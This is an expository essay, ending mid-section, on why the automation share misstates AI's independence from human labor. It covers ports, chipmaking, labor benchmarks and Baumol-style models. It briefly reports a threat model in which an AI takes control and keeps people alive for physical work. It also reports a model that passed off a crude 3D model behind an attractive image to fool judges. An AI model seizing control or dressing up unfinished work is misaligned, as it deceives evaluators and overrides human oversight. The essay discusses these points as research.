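# Why the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of AI's independence from human labor

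## What it would mean for AI not to need human labor

The automation share of a company, an industry or an economy is the fraction of a stated list of tasks that machines do without human labor. It is a poor measure of independence, though people often read it as one, because it doesn't show what would happen if people stopped working. Even if machines did 95% of the tasks that go into building and running artificial intelligence (AI), AI might not be close to managing without us, because those tasks might be unable to continue without something in the remaining 5%. The share can also understate independence, when people still do much of the listed work but little would change if they left.

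The APM Terminals Maasvlakte II container terminal in Rotterdam is an example of the first failure. Its operator describes it as fully automated. Computers control about 80% of the crane movements, people control the rest remotely, and 73 driverless vehicles carry the containers, according to APM Terminals' *Our Terminal*. But before a crane can lift a container off a ship, someone has to release the bars that hold it in place. This work, called lashing and unlashing, is still manual, and every attempt to automate it since 1958 has failed, according to the National University of Singapore's *Automated Lashing with Automatic Lashing Bars (ALBs) and Lashing Robots*.

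On October 8, 2025, Rotterdam's roughly 700 lashers went on strike for higher pay. They normally handle 17,000 full import containers a day, a port spokesperson said in Maritime Professional's *Ship Backlog Grows Amidst Lashers' Strike at Rotterdam Port* (2025). Soon no container ship could unload and about 25 were waiting off the coast, the port authority acknowledged in *Court intervenes in Rotterdam's biggest ever lasher strike* (2025), published by the ITF, the international federation to which the lashers' union belongs. Schuler (2025) reports in *48-Hour Lashing Strike Halts Container Operations at Port of Rotterdam* that Maasvlakte II was among the terminals hit. Work continued on trains, trucks and barges, which need no lashing. During the strike, an emergency team of lashers released nine refrigerated containers of fresh fish that would otherwise have spoiled. A court suspended the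 strike from October 13, and the port expected to need the rest of the month to clear the backlog.

The label "fully automated" stayed accurate throughout. In *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, an article for the port of Barcelona, Garrido explains that the label applies to a terminal that automates all movements within the yard and between yard and dock. Lashing isn't included because it happens on the ship. Rotterdam needs more than 700 people. Tug crews and pilots stayed at work, and the port would presumably have stopped without them too.

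A strike of this kind is a natural version of the removal test, which measures how far and how soon output would fall if a given group of people stopped working. Chip making had a milder strike on the night of April 23, 2026, when many workers at Samsung, a leading maker of memory chips, skipped their shift after a protest over pay. Output of memory chips fell 18%, and output at the foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, fell 58%, according to union figures in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). These figures cover one night with only some of the staff away. A longer strike could also reduce output before it starts and after it ends. Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung began feeding fewer wafers into its lines before an 18-day strike planned for that May, and that an analyst estimated it could take another two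 to three weeks afterwards to restart and stabilize these "highly automated" lines.

### Self-sufficient AI

To test whether AI as a whole needs human labor, we can imagine removing every human. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they run on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra proposes this milestone as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", a term that people stretch to fit very different systems.

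Meeting this definition would take a great deal of physical work. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair, and eventually replace, the power plants, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they might at first fit more copies of themselves onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but that gain runs out. They would then need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new power sources and buildings to house the chips. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for raw materials that run short, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

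The AI production chain is everything needed to keep AI running and to make more of it, and it is hard to say where it ends. Chip factories need ores, ores need mines and transport, and each of those needs thousands of parts from elsewhere. Clara Collier, the editor who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, raised this difficulty with Cotra and doubted that anyone would have much reason to automate some of the more remote suppliers. Cotra answered that robots able to learn many kinds of work would do those suppliers' work too, much as language models learned to write code, essays and conversation at around the same time after training on a broad mix of text.

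The milestone matters for AI risk because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also end itself. The research group AI Impacts has made this argument, pointing out that people run the power plants. Cotra notes that an AI might still take control earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work it could not yet do.

### Ability, deployment and independence

Work can still depend on people after a machine becomes able to do it, because the machine may not yet be deployed. The Singapore group, for example, has built a demonstrator of a lashing robot. Even if a later version worked perfectly, Rotterdam's ships would still wait during a strike until someone had built enough of these robots, installed them and put them to use.

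The gap is wider for physical work than for software. Even if robots became able to do most manual tasks within a few years, factories would still have to build them one at a time, as Denain and Rivière note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could carry on civilization by itself if all humans vanished and it found itself in a robot body, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*. This definition assumes the AI already has a body, while Cotra's does not. If people still built and maintained the power plants on the day they all died, AI systems that could in principle have run those plants might not manage to build the robots before the grid failed.

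Knowing which tasks machines already do does not fully settle whether AI production would continue with no people at all. Machines might do every task on a list and still fail because the list left something out. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. Much of what those people knew about particular machines was never written down, and Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this sort of knowledge because it is profitable, or that more capable systems will work it out by trial and error. The share of tasks automated can also understate AI's independence. AI could already be independent while people still hold jobs all along the production chain, if it had enough spare robots, and enough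 fuel and parts in stock, to take over when those people died, before anything vital broke down.

So Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. That seems like a flaw for measuring how capable AI has become, but Cotra calls it "a feature rather than a bug". Cotra expects that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will rush to use it because it will make production faster and cheaper. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies can enter their suppliers' business if the suppliers are slow to adopt AI. Cotra therefore doubts that deployment would lag ability by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer lag disagrees with Cotra about the future rather than about a definition, and a good forecasting target should reveal such disagreements.

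Lee expects a longer lag. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about a company's sidewalk delivery robots, which already worked and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown, but the robots are not everywhere, perhaps because repairs are expensive and profits are thin. For humanoid robots, Lee estimates ten to twenty years between a good prototype and hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable units. Lee also questions the incentive. Replacing a chip factory's staff saves thousands of salaries, but the gain is modest if the factory runs no faster without them. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more factories, since chip makers are not expanding fast enough to meet demand from AI companies. The delivery robots are decent evidence that working machines can spread slowly, but weaker evidence about chipmaking, where demand exceeds supply. There, the incentive depends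 on whether a shortage of workers is what limits production. These disagreements are a large part of why Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty.

### Milestones short of full independence

Self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful to policymakers. Some of these are based on how many people a given population of AI systems would need to keep going, and others on how skilled those people would have to be. An AI population that depends on specialized chip engineers differs from one that depends on unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, whom the AI tells what to pick up and where to put it. Lee agrees that the second arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, but hopes nobody would put up with it.

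In a later post on the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades independence by the size of the loss when people leave. The scheme applies to one sector at a time:

- *Adequacy* is the point at which removing all the humans first cuts output by less than 100%. Machines alone can just about limp along.
- *Parity* is the point at which removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the humans would.
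- *Supremacy* is the point at which output would go up if the humans left.

By this standard, farming has made no progress toward independence from human labor in a thousand years. Without people, the tractors would stand idle and 100% of the harvest would be lost, as it would have been in the Middle Ages. Removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. Because the two losses add up to far more than 100%, the harvest can't be divided into a share produced by machines and a remainder produced by people.

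Adequacy in AI production is also slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. A chain of unattended factories that made chips more slowly than the old ones wore out would be adequate but not self-sufficient, because the AI population would shrink.

### Tasks, complements and σ

Farming gives such lopsided results because its tasks depend on one another. Economists use "task" to mean a piece of work that production requires, whoever or whatever does it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give "till the soil" and "plant the seed" as examples. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the task is the same. A task is automated when machines take it over from people. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as interchangeable within a single task, so whichever is cheaper does it.

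Tasks are complementary when each is needed, so that more of one cannot fully make up for too little of another. A farmer who hasn't planted seed cannot make up for it by tilling the field a second time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to a second, σ is roughly the percentage by which use of the first rises relative to the second. Crane lifts and unlashing have a σ well below 1, at least over a few weeks, because a port that paid half as much for crane lifts would still need every container unlashed. Carrying containers inland by truck and by barge probably has a σ above 1. If trucks became cheaper, a good deal of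 cargo would move to the road, and if the barges stopped running, trucks could take much of their load.

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above or below 1. If two equally important tasks, A and B, produce total output Y, the standard formula, which Jones and Tonetti also use, gives 1/Y = 1/A + 1/B when σ is 0.5 and √Y = √A + √B when σ is 2.

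| | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 100, B = 1 | A = 100, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Output when σ = 2 | 4 | 121 | 100 |

Suppose machines do task A and people do task B, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. When σ is 2, a hundredfold improvement in the machines raises output thirtyfold, and output falls by about a sixth if the people then leave. When σ is 0.5, the same improvement does not quite double output. However good the machines become, output can never exceed 1, the amount of B that people supply, and without the people it is zero. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, which is what Jones and Tonetti mean by "weak links". Even if machines did 999 of a thousand tasks, the people's task would still limit output, and output would still be zero without them.

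### The day before and the day after

The share of tasks automated can also understate AI's independence from human labor, as Cotra's remarks on chess illustrate. Computers now play so well that a human partner can only hold them back, and a human-computer team can at best draw against a computer, by having the human defer to the machine on every move. If the human moves the pieces and the task list counts only "moves made by hand", the automation share is zero, yet the computer would play just as well without the human. Similarly, people in parts of the AI production chain could end up signing off on decisions or tending equipment when their work is no longer needed.

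Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, with robots working throughout the supply chain, people still doing odd tasks here and there, and no clear view of how replaceable those people are. Measures of automation would be most useful then. One way to judge them is to imagine that independence arrives overnight. On Monday, AI production would still eventually stop if every human died. By Tuesday it would continue, because machines can now do the last task that only people could do. The share of tasks automated might rise from 99.9% to 100% between the two days, or it might stay at 60% because nobody has yet lost a job. Any other measure, whether it counts wages, working hours or people, can be judged the same way, by comparing its value the day before independence with its value the day after.

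## How the share of tasks automated is calculated

To calculate the share of tasks automated, researchers choose a list of tasks, someone to judge whether machines can do each one, a rule for tasks that machines only partly do, and a weight for each task. Different choices give very different figures. In 2026, the best AI systems completed about 16% of one list of freelance projects and earned 65% of the marks on one list of office tasks. One study rated 61.6% of a standard list of tasks as open to automation in China and 3.3% in South Sudan.

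### Choosing the tasks

Most studies of AI and jobs start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It contains nearly 19,000 tasks, such as negotiating prices with customers or keeping customer records. The database suits research on jobs because its occupations match those in official statistics on employment and pay.

O\*NET, the usual list, suits research on AI's independence less well because it leaves out some of the people in the AI production chain. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research group Cohere Labs, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, who help build language models and whom companies often hire outside the United States.

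Other researchers build their lists from work that clients have paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version that a professional delivered. The projects, which include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis, cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, because the index excludes physical work, teamwork, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear. An AI system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to tutor a student or manage a project. Companies that report what share of their code AI writes are measuring an even narrower range of work.

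### Exposure, use and completion

A task can count as automated if AI could help with it (exposure), if people already use AI for it (observed use), or if AI finishes it without a human (completion). Only completion fits the definition of an automation share, but exposure figures are the most widely quoted.

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model would let a worker do it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. By that standard, 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. If every task in a job only just met the standard, the job's exposure would be 100%, yet it would still take a person half as many hours as before. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares the scores with working conditions,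 warns that they are not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

Lund and colleagues reviewed how others have since used these scores. Policy studies still rely on them, although they describe what a language model of early 2023 could do and the best models have since improved by about 26% on one index of AI capabilities. The scores also use American occupational categories, so a Danish study had to drop the occupations that had no clean match in the international classification. And they are based on the assumption that a job is the sum of separate tasks, which leaves out judgment, trust and unwritten knowledge. Eloundou's group acknowledged that if this assumption fails, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". One attempt to update the method, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), keeps the four classes of exposure from the 2023 study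 but redefines them for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates exposure separately for each of 124 economies instead of assuming that a task is equally exposed everywhere. It used a language model to classify 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each economy by whether existing technology, including robots and ordinary software, could feasibly shift a meaningful part of the labor under local conditions. It found 61.6% of tasks exposed in China and 3.3% in South Sudan. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings would have been "exposed" by the American standard but were not by the local one. Firms there may lack the machinery, digital records or connected systems that automation needs.

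The most detailed source on observed use is the Economic Index from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) defines an automation share as the share of conversations in which Claude does a task with little or no input from the user. The user might give a single instruction ("translate this document") or ask for a few corrections along the way. Work that nobody brings to Claude doesn't enter the calculation. Someone who had Claude translate two documents and spent the rest of the work week on phone calls would have an automation share of 100%.

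Anthropic also estimates what share of each occupation's tasks people already do with Claude. In addition, it surveyed about 9,700 users on what share of their own work AI could do entirely alone. Their estimates were higher than observed use and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents use Claude frequently, and about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

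Usage records also show differences in how people use AI for what a list of tasks would count as the same task. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude's ordinary chat and office tools, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. With Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work alone for long stretches, the median was one human prompt.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring completion. When it came out in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, finished 2.5% of the projects to a standard a reasonable client would accept. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since. Even in these projects, a person has written the brief and gathered the files before the AI starts. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand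 and Burnham, 2026) reviews this index and two similar ones, and concludes that high scores would not imply the end-to-end automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Researchers built all these measures to study jobs and the spread of AI, and they are useful for that. Schaal (2025) notes in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that Eloundou's scores have a correlation above 0.7 with actual use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In 19 of 23 European countries, adding the scores from Garg and colleagues to older measures improved predictions of how many firms use AI. A government deciding where to offer retraining needs to know which occupations AI is likely to change, and it can find that out without knowing whether production would continue if the workers left.

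### Who judges, and what counts as done

People can't test 19,000 tasks one by one, so researchers usually ask a language model to rate the task descriptions. The result can depend heavily on the model. Yin and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues discuss, gave the 2023 instructions unchanged to three recent models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

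Other instructions give more consistent results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models rate 17,951 tasks, and their average scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. The paper's scores correlate at about 0.91 with the 2023 scores, but only at around 0.4 without the tasks that the models ruled out as physical. The two sets of scores therefore match closely on which tasks are physical, but much less on how far AI can do the others.

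Judging finished work is harder than rating descriptions. For the Remote Labor Index, three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge, which it tuned until it matched human verdicts on older models. But the AI judge passed far too much work from newer models, including 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 hid the crudeness of its 3D model by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator, so a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. An automation share that relies on AI judges could therefore rise because AI systems have become better at producing work that looks finished.

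Researchers also have to decide how to count partly finished work. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for it, so a floor plan with one wrong dimension can count the same as an empty file. The research organization Epoch AI does give partial credit. It set six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading models averaged 65% of the available marks, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In November, Epoch tested another group of six that included two newer leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

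An average of 65% could mean that AI completes 65% of the tasks and fails the others, or that it does 65% of every task and a person has to finish each one. In the second case, no task would get done without people.

Some exposure scores try to allow for the human part by discounting tasks. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, calculate a score for each occupation in a given region and year:

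score = sum over tasks of (weight × AI ability × coverage × adoption)

Each task's weight reflects how important and relevant it is to the occupation. Its coverage starts at 1 and is reduced if keywords in its description suggest that it needs a person. The reduction is 25% for personal rapport, 30% for legal accountability, 40% for physical presence and 20% for frequent exceptions. Only one of a services sales representative's 15 tasks, negotiating prices or terms, triggers a reduction. That task's coverage is 0.75, and the average for the job is 0.98. If AI could do the other 14 tasks but customers insisted on negotiating with a person, the company would sell nothing without its representatives, but the reduction would have lowered the score by only about 2%.

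### One job, four automation shares

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks. Nine of them take 60 hours in total and pay $1 an hour. The tenth takes 40 hours and pays $2 an hour, so the whole job costs $140. Machines then take over the nine tasks completely for a total of $5, while a person still does the tenth, and the job now costs $85. The share automated is 90% by number of tasks, 60% by hours before automation, 43% by cost before automation, and 6% by cost after it.

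| Weight given to each task | Calculation | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (a simple count) | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Hours it used to take | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| What it used to cost | 60 / 140 | 43% |
| What it costs now | 5 / 85 | 6% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The count shows how many of the listed tasks machines have taken over. It is the easiest to calculate and the easiest to change by accident, because it depends on how finely the work is divided. Splitting the tenth task into ten smaller ones would lower the share from 90% to 47% (9 of 19) with no change in the work.

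Weighting tasks by the hours people used to spend on them shows how much working time machines have freed, which is useful for planning staff numbers. Weighting them by their former wage cost shows how much of the old wage bill went to tasks that machines now do. This is a better guide to the income at stake, because an hour of the tenth task paid twice as much. Both weightings depend on how people worked before automation, so they become harder to interpret as time passes.

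Weighting tasks by their present cost measures the share of today's spending on the job that goes to machines. That share is only 6% because the machines are so cheap, and the other 94% goes to labor. If the machines' cost halved again, their share would fall to about 3%, although they would be doing the same work.

The first results of the Remote Labor Index show the same effect on a smaller scale. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 out of $143,991). xAI's Grok 4 completed more projects than OpenAI's GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858), so which model automated more depends on whether projects are weighted equally or by value. Mazeika and colleagues also report how much the cost of the whole bundle would fall if clients used AI wherever it did an acceptable job for less. In the ten-task job, the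 cost would fall by 39%, from 140 to 85.

Present hours are a possible fifth choice, but an hour of machine time is hard to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. By that measure, AI did 86% of the work. But an agent may do a person's week of work in an hour, or spend that hour on something nobody will use, so the share of hours is a poor measure of how much of the company's output comes from AI.

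Any of these shares can also change for reasons that have little to do with machines. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about published indices of AI activity. One index compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring, so it rises if firms hire more AI specialists or fewer of everyone else. Readers can't tell which happened unless the publisher releases both counts. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) found a slight rise in the proportion of conversations in its February 2026 data where people worked with Claude collaboratively, but Claude may still have been completing more tasks alone than before if total use was growing.

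### Tasks that are not yet on the list

All four shares in the example use a list of tasks made before automation. But automation also creates work. Once machines do the nine tasks, someone may need to check the results, a task that wasn't on the list because nobody had to do it. If checking takes 10 hours, the automation share by count is still 90% on the old list, but 82% (9 of 11) on an updated one. The share on the old list would still be 90% even if checking took 60 hours and automation saved no working time.

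Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees instead build tools to summarize and monitor what the agents are doing, which the researchers call "meta-work". *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a human.

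Some researchers have started to include such work. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, divides a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, those it helps with, those it automates and new ones that it creates. Gupta and Kumar name seventeen emerging kinds of job, many of which involve supervising AI or working alongside it. The Department of Labor revises O\*NET every quarter, adding some tasks and dropping others. These revisions make the list more accurate, but they also make it harder to compare the automated share over time, because adding a new human task can lower the share even if machines still do every task they did before.

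Even a complete list of tasks would not show how much the new work matters. An agent that needs a person's approval stops when that person leaves, while an agent whose reports someone only skims keeps going. The list would probably record both people's work as the same human task, "supervise AI agents".

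## Why the remaining human tasks take a growing share of cost

Machines took over 90% of the tasks in the ten-task job, but those tasks then made up only 6% of its cost. Automation often has this effect because it makes the automated tasks cheap, so the people who do the rest account for a larger share of the cost. The economist William Baumol worked out this mechanism in the 1960s, using live music as his main example.

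### Baumol's argument

Baumol and Bowen noted in *Performing Arts* (1966) that output per hour of work across the economy had risen by about 2% a year for half a century, but that live performance left little room to save labor. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players put in a total of three hours of work, and nobody has found a way to perform it with much less.

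In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) turned this observation into a model of the economy. In "progressive" activities such as manufacturing, output per hour keeps rising. In nonprogressive ones such as teaching and live performance, it rises only occasionally. The difference comes from the role of labor. Manufacturers are free to cut the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers don't care about them, whereas a concert audience is paying for the work itself.

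Musicians can take other jobs, so in the long run orchestras have to raise pay roughly as fast as factories do. Suppose that labor is the only cost, and that productivity and wages in factories both rise by 2% a year. A factory's product then costs the same to make as before. The musicians' wages also rise by 2%, but they play no more music per hour, so a concert costs 2% more every year. After 35 years, it costs twice as much relative to the factory's product. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

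A higher price doesn't always mean a larger share of spending, because customers may buy less. Baumol thought they would keep paying for higher education and retailing, which would then employ more and more of the workforce. But large private houses with many servants had already almost disappeared, and he thought restaurants serving true haute cuisine might shrink to a small luxury trade. He showed that if customers cut back exactly in proportion to the rise in price, each sector's share of spending stays constant, while the output of the sector with stagnant productivity becomes vanishingly small relative to that of the sector with growing productivity. So the remaining human work takes a growing share of cost only if people can't easily do without it.

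Baumol later found the same pattern in computing. His *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that "handicraft" work, such as writing software, rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% during the 1970s. The share rose because hardware had become so cheap.

### Applying the argument to AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies Baumol's argument to tasks, with automated tasks in the role of manufacturing and the tasks people still do in the role of live performance. Benjamin Jones, who cowrote it, gives an example in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Combine harvesters help keep the price of corn at the farm to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and retailing, which still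 involve many tasks that machines do badly or not at all.

A small version of the model that Aghion and colleagues use shows how the shares of cost change. It has these quantities:

- β (beta) is the fraction of tasks that machines do. People do the rest, a fraction 1 − β.
- k is machine capacity. It rises if there are more machines or if each one gets more done.
- Labor is fixed at one unit.
- Y is total output.
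- σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5.

One unit of machine capacity does one unit of any automated task, and one unit of labor does one unit of any other task. Machines spread evenly over the automated tasks, so each gets k/β units of capacity. People spread evenly over the rest, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − β) units of labor. This is 1 unit when people do every task and 10 when they do only a tenth of them.

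The next step is to combine the tasks into total output. When σ is 0.5, 1/Y is the average, over all tasks, of 1 divided by the amount of the task that gets done. This is the rule from the earlier example with tasks A and B, except that it takes an average instead of a sum. For an automated task, 1 divided by the amount is β/k. These tasks make up a fraction β of the total, so they contribute β × β/k, or β²/k. For a human task, 1 divided by the amount is 1 − β, and these tasks make up a fraction 1 − β, so they contribute (1 − β)². Adding the two contributions gives 1/Y, and therefore:

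Y = 1 / [β²/k + (1 − β)²]

To find labor's share, the model assumes competitive markets, in which the wage equals the extra output from a little more labor. If the amount of labor were L instead of 1, the human term would be (1 − β)²/L. Differentiating Y with respect to L, and then setting L back to 1, gives a wage of (1 − β)²Y². With only one unit of labor, this is also the whole wage bill. Dividing it by output gives:

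labor's share = (1 − β)² / [β²/k + (1 − β)²]

The two terms in the bracket measure how much the automated tasks and the human tasks each limit output, and income divides between machines and people in the same proportion.

### Better machines at 90% automation

Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks and only their capacity changes. The human term stays at 0.1², or 0.01, while the machine term, 0.81/k, shrinks as machines improve.

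| Machine capacity, k | Output | Labor's share | Wage | Total paid for machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 81 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 93% | 86 | 7 |

When k is 9, a unit of machine capacity and a unit of labor each earn 1, so the machines are worth as much as nine extra workers and labor gets a tenth of the income. Aghion and colleagues point out that automating more tasks raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labor. Here each automated task gets 10 units of capital and each human task gets 10 units of labor, so firms would gain nothing by automating another task.

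Raising k to 81 means that machines do nine times as much of each of their tasks. With σ at 0.5, the use of machines relative to labor rises only with the square root of the fall in their relative price, so firms will use nine times as much machine work alongside the same amount of human work only if its relative price falls 81-fold. Spending on machines relative to labor then falls to a ninth of its earlier level, from nine times the spending on labor to an equal amount.

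By the time k reaches 1,000, total spending on machines has dropped from 25 to 7, although they do about 12 times as much work. Nearly all the income goes to people, who still do the same tenth of the tasks. Weighted by current cost, the automated share has fallen from 90% to 50% to 7%, while the unweighted share has stayed at 90%.

If people supply one unit of labor and machines do 90% of the tasks, output can never pass 100, because the human term stays at 0.01 even with unlimited machines. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones illustrates such limits with desktop computers, which have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, although we aren't 100 million times more productive.

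If the people left, the amount of each human task would be zero and so would output. This is true in all three rows, whether labor receives 10% of the income or 93%. (These figures are for everyone leaving at once. Removing workers in steps has a different effect, which depends on how large their share is.)

### Two opposing forces

In practice, machines take over new tasks while they are also getting better at the old ones, and these changes push labor's share in opposite directions. Dividing the machine term by the human term shows both effects:

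machines' share / labor's share = [β/(1 − β)]² / k

Automating more tasks raises β and lowers labor's share, while improving the machines raises k and increases labor's share. Aghion and colleagues describe the result as a race between these two effects.

Suppose that k is 81 and machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, which raises β from 90% to 95%. Labor's share falls from 50% to 18%. Output rises from 50 to 73, because people can now put twice as much work into each remaining task, while the machines are spread only slightly more thinly. But the wage falls from 25 to 13. If k is 1,000, the same step reduces labor's share from 93% to 73% but raises the wage from 86 to 216. Human work limited output much more in this case, so easing that limit increased output enough to raise the wage even though labor's share fell.

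Better machines can then reverse the fall in labor's share. That share would return to 50% once k reached 361 with 95% of tasks automated, or 9,801 with 99% automated. Three economies with automation shares of 90%, 95% and 99% could therefore all pay half their income to workers, and none of them could produce anything without those workers.

The model also helps explain why Benjamin Jones worries about machines that are only "marginally better" than people. Before any automation, one unit of labor produces 1 and receives all of it. If machines that cost as much as people take over 90% of the tasks, labor's share drops to 10% and the wage is still 1 (the first row of the table). The wage rises as the machines improve beyond that point, to about 1.2 when k is 10 and 25 when k is 81. Jones therefore argues that if AI is going to replace workers at a task, they should hope it is far better than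 they are.

Which force is stronger depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast machine capacity grows. Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't yet know enough to settle this in general. One of their simulations starts with no tasks automated, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automation share approaches 100%, but machines' share of income rises only to about a third. Workers still receive about two-thirds, even though they do almost none of the tasks. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, machines' share of income approaches 100% instead.

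### When σ is 1 or more

All of these results use a σ of 0.5. The table below keeps 90% of tasks automated and shows labor's share for other values.

| σ | k = 9 | k = 81 | k = 1,000 | Output at k = 1,000, with people and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 93% | 93 and 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 694 and 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 919 and 900 |

When σ is exactly 1, the fall in the price of machine work and the rise in its use cancel out, so labor's share stays at 10% however good the machines become. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses this case for its main model, in which labor's share of cost equals the share of tasks that machines don't do. Its appendix shows that for other values of σ, labor's share also depends on the wage and the cost of capital. Anyone who takes an automation share of 90% to mean that workers receive a tenth of the income is therefore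 assuming that σ is 1.

When σ is 1, output can grow without limit, because enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work. But output is still zero without any human work, so production depends completely on labor even though labor's share of cost is low and constant.

When σ is above 1, better machines reduce labor's share of cost because firms shift so much spending toward the tasks that have become cheap. People also stop being essential to production. With σ at 2 and k at 1,000, output falls by only 2% if all workers leave.

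The value of σ matters a great deal even below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline for the US economy, and with that value labor's share at k = 81 would be 95% instead of 50%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides on an earlier version of their model, show how σ affects the most that machines could add to output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of cost, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

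[1/(1 − s)] raised to the power σ/(1 − σ)

They apply this to all cognitive tasks, which they assume make up a third of cost. Output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the possible gain has no limit. In the example with 90% automation and σ at 0.5, machines account for half of cost at k = 81, so infinitely good machines could at most double output, from 50 to the ceiling of 100.

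### If machines can do the last tasks

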